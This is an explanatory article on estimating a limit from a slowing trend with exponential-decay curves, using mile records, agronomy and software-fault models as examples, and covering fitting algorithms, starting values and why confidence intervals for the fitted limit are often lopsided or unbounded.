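# Estimating a limit from a slowing trend with exponential-decay curves

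## The exponential approach to a limit

An exponential approach to a limit is a curve that moves towards a fixed value, covering the same fraction of the remaining distance in each equal period. Forecasters use it for series that improve by smaller and smaller amounts, such as sporting records. They fit the curve to past values and estimate the best value the series can approach from the level at which the curve flattens out.

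The men's mile record is a typical case. *Josh Kerr took the mile record* (2026), an article in the London business newspaper City AM, gives the record as 4 minutes 10.4 seconds in 1926, 3:49.4 in 1976 and 3:42.66 after Kerr's run in 2026. Runners took 21 seconds off the record in the first fifty years and less than seven in the second. New records have also become rare. The one Kerr broke had stood for 27 years, according to Marathon Handbook's *Why Josh Kerr’s Mile Record Won’t Get 27 Years*.

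A forecaster can use the curve to estimate the record's limit and how close the record already is to it. The curve approaches the limit but never reaches it, so the forecaster can only estimate when the record will come within a chosen distance of the limit.

### From a shrinking gap to a curve

The model rests on a single assumption: the rate of improvement is proportional to the gap, meaning the distance between the current value and the limit. Write y(t) for the value at time t and b for the limit. For a falling series such as race times the gap is y − b, and the assumption becomes

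dy/dt = −k(y − b)

where k is a positive number, the rate constant. Since b stays fixed, the gap changes exactly as fast as y does. Calling the gap g, this means dg/dt = −kg. Dividing by g and integrating gives ln g = −kt + constant, so g = c·exp(−kt), where c is the gap at time zero. Adding b back produces the curve:

y(t) = b + c·exp(−kt)

The limit b, or asymptote, is a floor for a falling series and a ceiling for a rising one. The same equation covers both because c is positive when the series starts above its limit and negative when it starts below. The rate constant k sets the speed of the approach, which is easier to think about as a half-life. The gap between the series and its limit halves every ln 2 / k units of time, or roughly 0.69 / k, whether the gap is large or small.

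A small invented series makes this concrete. It runs 100, 90, 84, 80.4, 78.24, 76.94, and its limit is 75.

| Step | Value | Improvement | Gap to 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | | 25 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 84 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 78.24 | 2.16 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 76.94 | 1.30 | 1.94 |

Suppose a series follows the curve y = L + ce^(−kt), falling from 100 toward a limit L of 75, and each step multiplies the remaining gap by 0.6. Then c is the starting gap, 25, and k is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 per step. This rate closes 40% of the gap per step, not 51%, because the gap shrinks continuously during the step. The half-life is about 1.36 steps, and the series first comes within one unit of the limit at step 7. A rising series with the same k and limit, but with c equal to −25, would start at 50 and continue 60, 66, 69.6.

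The improvements in the table shrink by the same factor as the gap, so three consecutive values are enough to calculate the limit. With 100, 90 and 84, the improvements are 10 and 6, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.6. The improvements from 100 onward form a geometric series with the sum 10 + 6 + 3.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25, so the limit is 100 − 25 = 75.

The same arithmetic works on the mile. The record improved by 21.0 seconds in the first half-century and 6.74 in the second, a ratio of 0.32, which puts the limit at about 3:39.5 and the half-life at about 30 years. This result is close to worthless as evidence, because the curve has three adjustable numbers and will pass exactly through any three equally spaced points that show a slowdown. The fit therefore doesn't test the assumption of exponential decay.

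The best general argument for assuming that improvement is proportional to the gap is mathematical, since nothing in physiology requires it. If the rate of improvement depends smoothly on the gap and falls to zero when the gap does, the rate is almost always approximately proportional to the gap when the gap is small. This argument applies only near the limit, and nobody knows beforehand whether a series is near. It also has exceptions, such as a rate proportional to the square of the gap, in which case the series still approaches a limit but far more slowly than any exponential.

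### Straight lines and S-curves

A straight line is the obvious alternative and works well over short periods. It assumes the same improvement every year, so it has no limit. In Anne Arundel Community College's *Line of Best Fit*, a class exercise, students use seven mile records from 1967 to 1993 to predict when the record will be 3:42.6. The least-squares line through those points falls by about 0.27 seconds a year and reaches that time around 2000. Kerr's time in 2026 was still 0.06 seconds slower.

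If the line is extended further, it gives the absurd result of a mile run in zero seconds around the year 2830. Club Vita, a company that analyses longevity data for pension schemes, got a similar result for the 100 metres, where its extrapolated trend reached zero seconds in 3175. The company commented that the method cannot be appropriate to use indefinitely. In *Are there limits to running world records?*, Nevill and Whyte (2005) also objected that the linear models earlier researchers had fitted to twentieth-century records imply that women will eventually run faster than men.

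Nevill and Whyte proposed a flattened S-curve as a replacement. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off, whereas an exponential approach improves fastest at the very beginning. But the two behave alike near the limit. In the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, the rate of improvement is proportional to the remaining gap multiplied by the progress already made. Late in the process, the progress made hardly changes, so the rate depends almost entirely on the gap, and the logistic equation becomes nearly the same as the exponential one.

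The mile record seems to have followed a full S-curve. *PROGRESS* (1966), a newspaper list in New Zealand's Papers Past digital archive, gives the record as 4:10.4 in 1923, 4:01.4 in 1945 and 3:51.3 in 1966. The record fell 9.0 seconds in the first 22 years and 10.1 seconds in the next 21, so progress was, if anything, getting quicker. It then slowed, with the record falling 5.0 seconds between 1966 and 1985 and 3.7 seconds in the 41 years from 1985 to 2026. An exponential approach describes the period since the mid-1960s reasonably well but the century as a whole poorly, a difference that doesn't show in the three points fifty years apart.

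Exponential curves have worked better for runners' times at other distances. In 1998, Liu and Schutz compared linear and nonlinear models over several distances, and exponential decay appeared to be the most valid deterministic model for predicting performances, according to Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*. An exponential is hard to distinguish from an S-curve when the data start after the S-curve's fast middle stretch.

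### From fertilizer to footraces

The equation came to sport from agriculture. In 1909 the German agronomist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich proposed that each extra unit of fertilizer raises a crop's yield in proportion to how far the yield is from its maximum. *Critique of Mitscherlich's Law in Agronomy I* writes this law as a differential equation that matches the one above term for term, with the quantity of fertilizer in place of time. William Spillman independently arrived at the same response curve in the 1920s.

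Mitscherlich knew that the law fails for large doses, because with enough fertilizer yields decline instead of leveling off. The maximum in the equation made the curve fit over the range farmers cared about, and was not a yield at which any real field would level off. A fitted limit is therefore not necessarily a physical fact. But Mitscherlich took close agreement between the curve and the data as proof of the law. The agronomist van der Paauw rejected this because the curve came from the same data it was supposed to match.

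In 1951 the statistician W. L. Stevens gave the method its general form in the journal *Biometrics*, under the name "asymptotic regression". Stevens wrote the curve as y = α + βρ^x, where α is the limit, β is the starting gap and ρ is the factor by which the gap shrinks for each unit of x. This makes ρ equal to exp(−k), or 0.6 in the series above. Estimating all three numbers by hand was laborious. Stevens described an efficient procedure and supplied tables for five, six and seven equally spaced observations. The tables also gave the variances and covariances of the estimates, so a user could see how uncertain the limit was. Biologists and agricultural researchers adopted the method.

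Deakin (1967), in *Estimating Bounds on Athletic Performance*, gave a reason to think that athletic records approach a limit. Records can only improve or stay the same, since a slower time is not a record, and it is reasonable to assume that they are bounded. Plus Magazine, an online mathematics magazine, points out that no runner can finish in less than zero seconds. By a standard theorem, a sequence that moves in only one direction and cannot pass some bound must converge, so future performance has a limit. Others had already proposed estimating this limit by fitting a curve to the published records, and Deakin took up that idea using the mile as the example.

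### Knowing that a limit exists and knowing where it is

Deakin's argument is sound but establishes very little. Applied to the mile today, it places the limit somewhere between zero and 3:42.66. No finite list of records can narrow that range by logic alone, because future records could converge to any value in it. All the precision in a fitted limit comes from assuming that the gap between the record and the limit will keep shrinking at a constant rate.

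The date of Deakin's paper, 1967, shows how little the data may contribute. The mile record had by then been falling for four decades with no sign of slowing. If the intervals between the 1923, 1945 and 1966 records are treated as equal, the three-point arithmetic gives improvements that grow by a factor of 1.12. The formula then returns a "limit" of about 5:24, far slower than any record on the list, because the best-fitting exponential is moving away from that value. The theorem held in 1967 as it does now, but those three records contained no slowdown from which to estimate a limit.

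Some early predictions for the mile were too slow and others too fast. According to the magazine Outside, Arthur Kennelly predicted in 1906 that the fastest possible mile would be 3:58.1, a time that John Landy beat by a tenth of a second in 1954. Outside also lists a 1976 article in *Scientific American* that predicted a 3:30 mile by 2028.

With the assumption of a constant rate in place, a long and noisy series can still leave the limit wide open. Radicchi (2012), in *Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games*, examined the assumption directly, by measuring each Olympic champion's improvement on the previous champion as a fraction of the remaining gap. The limit is unknown, so Radicchi tried many values and kept the one for which these fractions came closest to a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For the men's 400 metres the best value was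 41.62 seconds, with an average of 6% of the gap closed per Games. That implies a half-life of about 45 years. The scatter around the average was large, with a standard deviation of 19%, and under those figures the winning time should get worse at more than a third of all Games. (Winning times, unlike records, can do that.)

Radicchi found the same pattern across 55 events in athletics and swimming. This is decent support for an exponential approach in the average trend, but weaker support for any particular limit, because the limit is chosen so that the gap to it fits the pattern, and many limits fit acceptably. In the 400 metres, any limit from 31.03 to 43.09 seconds was acceptable at the 5% significance level. For the women's 100 metres, the best estimate was 9.72 seconds, but with data from only 19 Games, Radicchi could not rule out a limit of zero.

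The method did little better on the men's 100 metres, which had more data. Gold medallists' times gave a limit of 8.28 seconds, and pooling all three medals moved it to 8.80. When the Games before 1928 were left out because their timing was unreliable, no limit clearly fitted best. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) used extreme value theory for the same event, which estimates the best possible performance from the spread of the fastest times instead of from a trend over the years. Its median estimate was 9.56 seconds, which is 0.02 seconds below Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, while the exponential limit from gold medallists' times is 1.3 seconds below the record.

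## Fitting the curve

A short formula gives the limit directly from three equally spaced values. Call the values y0, y1 and y2. The gap shrinks by the same factor in both steps, so

(y1 − b) / (y0 − b) = (y2 − b) / (y1 − b)

Cross-multiplying gives (y1 − b)² = (y0 − b)(y2 − b). Both sides contain b², which cancels, and solving for b leaves

b = (y0·y2 − y1²) / (y0 + y2 − 2·y1)

With 100, 90 and 84, the numerator is 8,400 − 8,100 = 300 and the denominator is 184 − 180 = 4, so the limit is 75, as before.

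The mathematician Alexander Aitken introduced an equivalent formula in 1926 to shorten calculations that approach their answer in ever smaller steps. His method, which is still in use, estimates the answer from the last three results. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, studied how a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls towards a floor as the model grows. They used Aitken's differencing to eliminate the unknown floor and obtain starting values for a fuller fit. Their curves are power laws, but a power law behaves like exponential decay towards a floor when each model is larger than the last by the same factor.

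The estimated limit is sensitive to errors in the data because the denominator is the difference between the two improvements, here 10 − 6, and a small error can greatly change a small difference. If the middle value were 91 instead of 90, the limit would drop from 75 to 59.5. At 92, the three points lie on a straight line, so the denominator is zero and there is no limit.

### Searching over the rate constant

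Real series have more than three values, and the values contain errors. Adding errors of up to 0.4 to the six-point series from the previous section gives 100.3, 89.6, 84.2, 80.7, 77.9 and 77.1. The three-point formula then gives a different limit for each set of three consecutive values: 78.7, 74.3, 66.7 and 76.8. Least squares uses all six values at once to find the b, c and k that minimise the residual sum, which is the sum of the squared differences between the data and the curve.

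Only k has to be found by search, because once k is fixed, ordinary linear regression gives b and c. For example, if k is 0.5, exp(−kt) takes the values 1, 0.607, 0.368, 0.223, 0.135 and 0.082 at the six time points, and the model y = b + c·exp(−kt) is a straight line in those values. The slope of that line is c and the intercept is b, which is the limit because exp(−kt) goes to zero as time passes. The forecaster therefore tries different values of k, runs a linear regression for each, and keeps the k with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

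| k | Limit b | Starting gap c | Residual sum | r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 68.98 | 29.79 | 8.04 | 0.979 |
| 0.40 | 72.62 | 26.85 | 2.70 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 74.80 | 25.26 | 0.56 | 0.999 |
| 0.53 | 75.29 | 24.92 | 0.47 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 76.25 | 24.27 | 1.08 | 0.997 |
| 0.70 | 77.27 | 23.59 | 3.65 | 0.991 |

The minimum is close to k = 0.53, with a limit of about 75.3. The curve that generated the data had k = 0.51 and a limit of 75, so the fit was close here. In the last row, however, the limit of 77.27 is above the final value of 77.1, which means the series has already passed it. Least squares does not prevent this, so a forecaster who wants a limit beyond the current record has to impose that as a separate condition.

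Statisticians call this model separable because its parameters split into a linear group (b and c) and a nonlinear group (k). Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models*, describe the general method of variable projection, which solves for the linear parameters at each trial value of the nonlinear ones. Golub and Pereyra published the method in 1973, along with an explicit formula for how the residuals change with the nonlinear parameters. According to *Eccentricity Reduction for Quasicircular Binary Evolutions* (2024), which applies the method to simulated orbits, variable projection is never worse than brute-force fitting of all the parameters and often succeeds where brute force fails, largely because it searches fewer dimensions.

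When k is the only nonlinear parameter, an even simpler safeguard is to plot the residual sum against k and check the whole curve for a second minimum. The plot also shows when a series isn't slowing down, because the residual sum then keeps falling as k approaches zero. As k falls, the fitted curve straightens into a line and its limit grows towards infinity.

### The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm

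Many programs adjust all three parameters together instead, using an algorithm that Kenneth Levenberg published in 1944 and Donald Marquardt rediscovered in 1963. Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, used it for their forecast of all Olympic world records. It starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly:

1. Compute the residuals r, the data minus the current curve.
2. Compute how much the curve would move at each time if each parameter changed slightly. For the exponential approach these sensitivities are 1 for b, exp(−kt) for c, and −c·t·exp(−kt) for k. They form a table J, the Jacobian, with one row per observation and one column per parameter.
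3. Solve (JᵀJ + λD)δ = Jᵀr for the step δ, where λ is a damping factor and D is a diagonal matrix that sets the scale for each parameter.
4. If the step lowers the residual sum, keep it and reduce λ. If not, discard it, increase λ and solve again.
5. Stop when the steps or the improvements become negligible.

When λ is zero, the method takes a Gauss-Newton step, which would reach the best fit exactly if the curve were linear in its parameters. Gauss-Newton is fast near the answer but unreliable far from it. A large λ shortens the step and turns it towards the direction in which the sum of squared residuals falls fastest.

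The damping matters when the fit to the six-point series starts from a bad guess, such as one that takes the last value as the limit (77.1), the total fall as the starting gap (23.2), and 2 as the rate constant, which is nearly four times too high. In the damped step, D contains the diagonal entries of JᵀJ.

| | b | c | k | Residual sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting guess | 77.1 | 23.2 | 2 | 145 |
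| After an undamped step | 79.0 | 21.3 | −0.70 | 673,000 |
| After a step with λ = 1 | 78.3 | 22.9 | 0.55 | 26.8 |

The undamped step overshoots and makes the rate constant negative, so the curve rises steeply away from the data. The damped step lands near the right rate, and a few more steps with smaller λ bring the limit down to 75.3.

Halving the step can also control the overshoot. R-universe's *Intro to nlsr* describes how nls, a standard fitting function in the statistical language R, uses Gauss-Newton steps by default and halves any step that makes the fit worse. Here, half of the undamped step gives a rate constant of 0.65 and a residual sum of 6.8.

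### Starting values and failures to converge

For a curve this simple, good starting values matter more than the choice of algorithm. R's self-starting routine for the exponential approach, SSasymp, calculates its own starting values. Pinheiro and Bates, in *Self-Starting nls Asymptotic Model*, define its three parameters as the limit, the value at time zero, and the natural logarithm of the rate constant k. Using the logarithm keeps k positive however far a fitting step overshoots.

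SSasymp starts with a rough estimate of the limit. In the R Project's source code, the estimate for a falling series is the lowest value minus one eighth of the range, which for the six points is 77.1 − 23.2/8 = 74.2. The routine subtracts this from the data, takes logarithms of the gaps and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a rough rate constant of 0.45. Starting from that value, it runs the separable fit, which gives 0.53. The resulting "starting values" are already the least-squares solution, so the full fit that follows barely changes them.

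For exactly three equally spaced points, the R Project's code uses a version of the three-point formula. It stops with an error if the two changes go in opposite directions or if either is zero, but it doesn't check that the improvements are shrinking. With the mile records of 1923, 1945 and 1966, treated as equally spaced, the improvements grow, so the calculated rate constant is negative and the code tries to take the logarithm of a negative number.

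Using calendar years for t causes a more ordinary problem. The constant c is then the gap at t = 0, about two thousand years ago. For the rough mile curve in the previous section, c would be about 3 × 10²⁰ seconds, and a tiny change in k would require an enormous change in c to keep the curve near the data. A starting guess of 0.5 per year for k also makes exp(−kt) so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so neither c nor k has any effect on the curve. Subtracting the first year from every date solves both problems. Berthelot and colleagues also rescaled each period they fitted to run from 0 to 1. Dividing a rate constant from such a fit by the observation window T gives a rate per year. For example, a rate constant of 3 over a window of 25 years is 0.12 per year.

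When two columns of J are nearly proportional, or one is nearly zero, the Gauss-Newton equations have no unique solution, and R's nls stops with the message "singular gradient". Besides badly scaled dates, a common cause is a series with little slowdown, because when k is small, changing b has almost the same effect as changing c. *Intro to nlsr* says the default method in nls stops this way unnecessarily in too many cases, and recommends Levenberg-Marquardt damping. Damping makes the equations solvable but adds no information to the data. If the series has no slowdown, the estimated limit in a damped fit may keep moving further away until the fit reaches its maximum number of iterations.

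Fitting can also fail when the data contain no error. The convergence test in nls compares the remaining numerical imprecision with the residual sum of squares, and when that sum is zero, the test compares one rounding error with another. For this reason, according to the R Project's documentation, the default settings generally fail on error-free data. The original series of 100, 90, 84 and so on would be error-free if continued without rounding. The scaleOffset setting removes the problem by adding a positive constant to the comparison.

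A fit can also converge without being the best one. According to R-universe's documentation for nls.lm, a separate Levenberg-Marquardt routine in R, one of the routine's stopping tests is also satisfied at a maximum or a saddle point. The usual safeguard is to run the fit from several starting points. *BoxBOD*, a problem that the US standards agency NIST provides for testing software, comes with two sets of starting values and certified answers. Its data are six measurements of the oxygen that a sample consumes over several days. Although its model is an exponential approach with only two parameters, NIST puts the problem in its "higher" class of difficulty.

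Several starting points may not be enough for models with more parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested the standard procedure for fitting language-model loss with a five-parameter power law that includes a floor. They ran a local optimiser from 3,125 starting points on each of four published data sets, then calculated the lowest possible fitting error. The error of the procedure's best fits was between 2% and 180% above that minimum. The exponential approach only requires a search over one parameter, k, so a fine grid can avoid this problem with little computation.

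### What least squares assumes about the errors

The algorithms above find the curve with the smallest residual sum. Whether that curve is a good estimate depends on the errors, which are the differences between the data and the true curve. Ordinary least squares works best when the errors average zero, have the same typical size throughout and are independent of one another.

The second of these conditions is often wrong but easy to fix. Errors may be proportional to the value, in which case a series that falls from 100 to 1 has errors a hundred times larger at the start than at the end. The early values would then dominate the fit, and the late ones, which are the most informative about the limit, would have little influence. Dividing each residual by its expected size before squaring corrects this. The correction makes little difference for race times, since the six-point series falls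 by only about a quarter and the mile record fell by even less.

Taking logarithms of the gaps, as SSasymp does for its first guess, changes the weighting in the other direction. An error of 0.3 is 1% of a gap of 25 but 15% of a gap of 1.94, so the final value counts far more than the first on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the final gap also depends most on the guessed limit. This is acceptable for finding a starting value, but it would be a poor final method unless the errors shrank along with the gap.

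Independence is harder to repair, and it matters most for the standard errors that software prints next to each estimate. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary if the same process produced new data. The usual formula estimates the error variance from the residuals and assumes that every observation brings fresh information. Even with independent errors the formula is only approximate for a nonlinear model, and Szentpéteri and colleagues warn that the resulting regions give "a false sense of security" in small samples. Their own method has exact coverage for any sample size, but it requires errors that keep the same joint distribution when their order or signs change at random. (How precisely the data fix the limit is the subject of the next section.)

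The errors in cumulative totals are not independent, because each total contains all the errors in the earlier ones plus a new one. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the ninth and tenth totals have a correlation of about 0.95. The totals form a smooth curve, which makes them look more precise than they are.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 epidemics at each of three noise levels. They fitted the same kind of model to the weekly case counts and to the running totals to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. The estimates were about right on average either way, but the nominal 99% confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of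 the time. Published work on the West African Ebola epidemic shows the same pattern. In a review, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, the median interval from running totals was about 85% narrower than the median from separate counts, although this compares just 11 models with 5.

Those figures don't apply to a record series, because it isn't a running total, but an error in one record can also persist into the next. Suppose an exceptional athlete reaches 77 at step 3 of the six-point series, when the true curve is at 80.4. The record at step 4 is still 77, even if that step's best performance lies exactly on the curve at 78.24, so one performance has put both points below the curve.

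The fit depends partly on how the forecaster lays out the data. A table with one row per year repeats each record until someone breaks it. The mile record that Kerr broke would fill 27 rows with a single performance. Repeating every row of a data set m times leaves the fitted curve unchanged but divides its standard errors by roughly √m, so the estimates look more precise even though there is no new information. A long run of identical values at the end also flattens the curve and pulls the estimated limit towards the current record.

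Berthelot and colleagues entered each record once, at its own date, which removes the copies. The errors are still dependent, because each new record has to beat the previous one. This layout also leaves out the years since the last record, so a fit to the mile in 2025 would have had its final data point in 1999 and ignored the 26 years that followed. Season's best times avoid most of these difficulties, since they can get worse from one year to the next. If only the records survive, a likelihood built for records is a better option because it accounts for the years without a new one.

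### Why a high r² says little about the limit

Most reports of a fitted curve include r², which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the data from their mean. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and a value of 0 means the curve fits no better than a horizontal line at the mean. When a series only ever improves, a horizontal line fits it poorly, and almost any curve that falls from roughly the first value to roughly the last will fit much better.

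For the six-point series, the fits in the earlier table have r² values from 0.979 to 0.999, which most readers would consider excellent, but their limits range from 69 to 77. At step 10, the curve with k = 0.3 predicts 70.5 and the curve with k = 0.7 predicts 77.3. Even a straight line has an r² of 0.88.

Berthelot and colleagues reported a mean adjusted r² (which includes a penalty for extra parameters) of 0.91 for their world-record curves and argued that such close fits refute the linear model. This is weak evidence without the linear fit's r² for comparison, because a straight line can fit almost as well even when the series truly follows an exponential. They also used adjusted r² to decide where to split each series into periods, which raises the reported value.

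r² is also a poor way to tell one curve from another. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, generated 2,000 data sets of 26 points at each of six noise levels from a known S-curve, and fitted nine S-shaped models to each data set. Even when the evidence strongly favoured the true model, r² often differed between models only in the third to fifth decimal place. At a moderate noise level, choosing the highest adjusted r² picked out the true model in 48% of data sets, compared with 83% for choosing by AICc, a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily in small samples. At the highest noise level, where the errors were about 4% of the data's range, the figures fell to 35% and 49%.

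## How precisely the data fix the limit

In an exponential approach, the data fix the limit through their curvature, that is, through how quickly the improvement slows down. Near any date, taken as t = 0, the curve is close to a quadratic:

y(t) ≈ α + βt + γt²

Here α is the level, β the slope and γ half the curvature. Expanding b + c·exp(−kt) in powers of t gives α = b + c, β = −ck and γ = ck²/2. Squaring β and dividing by 2γ leaves c, so

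b = α − β²/(2γ)

A modest amount of data is usually enough to estimate the level and slope well. But calculating the limit involves dividing by the curvature, which is small, and the limit grows without bound as the curvature approaches zero.

For the series 100, 90, 84, with time counted from the middle value, the level is 90, the slope is −8 and γ = 2. The formula gives a limit of 90 − 64/4 = 74, close to the exact 75 even though a quadratic ignores the higher terms. If an error of one unit lowers the last value to 83, closer to a straight line, the exact limit falls by 8.3 to 66.7. If the error instead raises the last value to 85, the limit rises by 5 to 80. With a last value of 82 the limit is 50, and with 81 it is zero. At 80 the points lie on a straight line and no limit exists.

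The formula for an exponential builds curvature into the fit, whether or not the data show any. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives an example with a logistic curve fitted to 14 days of software failures. The fitted curve only gets steeper over those 14 days. When extended to day 21, it starts to level off at about day 14.6, after the data end, so the slowdown comes from the logistic formula. Huynh also tried to infer the number of such turning points from simulated failure histories. In one group of 200, the procedure gave a single definite answer for 22 histories, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

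### A standard error for short windows

The curvature formula gives a rough standard error for the limit. Suppose n observations are evenly spaced over a window of length T, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. In a short window, nearly all the uncertainty in b comes from γ. The derivative of b with respect to γ is β²/(2γ²), which equals 2/k², so an error in γ produces an error in the limit about 2/k² times as large.

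The error in γ itself comes from ordinary regression. A straight line can imitate most of the variation in t² over the window, and the part it can't imitate has a variance of T⁴/180. The standard error of γ is therefore σ·√180 / (√n·T²), or about 13.4σ/(√n·T²). Multiplying by 2/k² gives

standard error of b ≈ 27σ / (√n·(kT)²)

The product kT determines how much of its starting gap the series closes during the window, which is 63% at kT = 1. The table compares the formula with the exact solution of the least-squares equations for many evenly spaced observations, both in units of σ/√n.

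| kT | Starting gap closed | Formula | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 39% | 107 | 108 |
| 1 | 63% | 26.8 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 86% | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The formula works well up to about kT = 2. Its result is a fifth too low at kT = 3 and about half the exact value at kT = 5. As the window grows, the result keeps falling towards zero, but the exact value can't fall below σ/√n, the standard error of a simple average.

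Window length affects precision far more than the number of observations does. If errors are 1% of the starting gap, estimating the limit with a standard error of 5% of that gap takes about 29 observations at kT = 1. At kT = 0.5 it takes about 460, because halving the window multiplies the required number by sixteen. With one observation a year, waiting until the window has doubled cuts the standard error by a factor of 5.7, while doubling the number of observations within the original window cuts it by a factor of only 1.4.

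We can check the formula on the six-point series with errors from the previous section. Its fit has k = 0.53 over a window of 5, so kT is 2.65, and the residuals give an estimate of 0.40 for σ. The formula gives a standard error of 0.62 for the limit, and the exact calculation gives 0.60. The agreement is partly luck, because two effects offset each other. The window is long enough for the formula to run low, but with so few points, the two end points carry more information about curvature than an even spread would, which lowers the exact value too.

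The formula also fails when the standard error it gives is large. The standard error of b divided by the gap in the middle of the window is roughly the relative error of the curvature. Once that ratio passes one half, the curvature is within two standard errors of zero, and a straight line describes the data reasonably well. The standard error then means very little, because the formula assumes that the limit responds in proportion to small errors. With records, the errors also aren't independent, so n overstates the amount of information.

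### Why the limit and the rate move together

It is hard to estimate b and k separately. For a falling series, a lower floor with a slower approach gives almost the same curve over the observed period as a higher floor with a faster approach. If the limit of the six-point series is fixed at 73, the best-fitting rate constant is 0.43; if it is fixed at 77, the best-fitting rate constant is 0.63. The two curves differ by less than one unit at every observed point but diverge after the last one.

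In the six-point fit, the correlation between the errors in b and k is 0.91. For many evenly spaced observations, it is also about 0.91 at kT = 3 and rises to 0.99 at kT = 1. In a short window, both estimates depend on the curvature, the one poorly measured quantity, so an error in the curvature moves both in the same direction. For a rising series the correlation is negative, so a higher estimated limit comes with a slower estimated rate.

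Because of this correlation, separate error bars for b and k are misleading. A reader could conclude that any limit in one range is compatible with any rate in the other, but most of those combinations fit the data badly. A short-term forecast can still be accurate when the estimated limit is useless, because the correlated errors in b and k largely cancel inside the window and just beyond it.

### Symmetric and profile intervals

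Most software reports the limit as an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. This implies that the limit is equally uncertain in both directions, which is wrong, as the arithmetic on the last value showed.

A profile interval avoids this. The forecaster fixes a candidate limit, refits c and k, records the sum of squared residuals, and repeats this over a range of candidates. The interval contains every limit whose sum is within a set allowance of the overall minimum. For 95% confidence, the allowance is 3.84σ² if the error size σ is known, and larger if σ is estimated from the residuals.

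For the six-point series, the symmetric 95% interval runs from 73.4 to 77.2 and the profile interval from 73.0 to 76.9. They differ little because the slowdown is clear. Even so, the symmetric interval includes limits above the last observed value of 77.1, while the profile interval extends further below the estimate, away from the data, than above it.

With weaker data the two methods give very different intervals. If the values 100, 90 and 84 each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated limit of 75 has a standard error of 10.0. The symmetric 95% interval is then 55.4 to 94.6, and its upper end is above both the second and third values. The profile interval extends up to about 84.3 and has no lower bound. This is because the second improvement is smaller than the first by 4, with a standard error of 2.45. That difference is only 1.6 standard errors from zero,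 so at the 95% level the data are compatible with no slowdown at all and give no basis for the symmetric interval's lower end of 55.4.

Radicchi's range of acceptable limits for the men's 400 metres is lopsided in the same way, extending from 10.6 seconds below the best estimate to only 1.5 seconds above it.

An interval with no lower end is correct when the data can't rule out a straight line, although statisticians sometimes treat it as a software failure. Even a proper profile interval depends on the exponential being the right curve, and other curves that fit equally well can have limits outside that interval.

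### When a count of faults has a finite total

In one model from software testing, the condition for a finite limit is exact. Testers find faults quickly at first and then more slowly, and they want to know how many the program contains. Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model assumes that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the expected number not yet found. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains that the model also assumes programmers repair each fault instantly and perfectly. The expected number found by time t is then b(1 − exp(−kt)), which starts at zero and exponentially approaches b, the expected total.

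Suppose testers find n faults at times t₁ to tₙ in a window from 0 to T. Discoveries follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a rate that changes over time. The logarithm of the likelihood is

n·ln b + n·ln k − k·Σtᵢ − b(1 − exp(−kT))

The maximum requires the derivatives with respect to b and k to be zero. The first condition gives b = n / (1 − exp(−kT)), so the estimated total is the number found divided by the share of faults that should have turned up by T. Putting this into the second condition and dividing by n gives

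mean discovery time = 1/k − T / (exp(kT) − 1)

The right-hand side approaches T/2 as k approaches zero and falls steadily as k grows, so a positive k can satisfy the equation only if the mean discovery time is before T/2, the midpoint of the window. If the mean is at or past the midpoint, the likelihood keeps rising as k shrinks towards zero and b grows without bound. This makes sense because a constant discovery rate would spread the faults evenly around the midpoint. *Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability* (Hossain and Dahiya, 1993) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimates to be finite, positive and unique. *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability* (Jean, 1998) covers such conditions for a wider family of models, including the case where testers record only counts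 per interval.

The estimated total rises steeply as the mean discovery day nears the midpoint of the test period. If testers find 50 faults in 100 days and the mean discovery day is 40, the estimated total is 71. It is 110 if the mean is day 45, 234 if it is day 48, and infinite if it is day 50. For 50 faults found at a constant rate, the mean day has a standard error of 4.1 days, so day 45 is little more than one standard error from day 50.

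Because the fit returns a finite total whenever the mean discovery time falls in the first half of the window, a finite estimate doesn't prove that a limit exists. When discovery isn't slowing at all, this happens by chance about half the time. Suppose a program contains many thousands of faults, and the first 50 are found over 100 days with a mean discovery time of day 45.9, one standard error early. The fit then estimates a total of 129 faults.

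In *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, Spreij (1985) derived the exact distribution behind this for the Jelinski-Moranda model, an older, related model with a fixed total. The same condition applies there, except that the window ends at the latest fault and the mean excludes that fault. Early in the testing of a large program, about half of all data sets give an infinite estimate.

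Spreij then tracked the estimates during testing at the Dutch Aerospace Laboratory, where testers eventually recorded 40 failures. A dash in the table means the bound is infinite or very large.

| Failures so far | Estimated total | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 123 | – |
| 14 | 16 | 60 |
| 20 | 111 | – |
| 30 | 39 | 113 |
| 34 | 38 | 54 |
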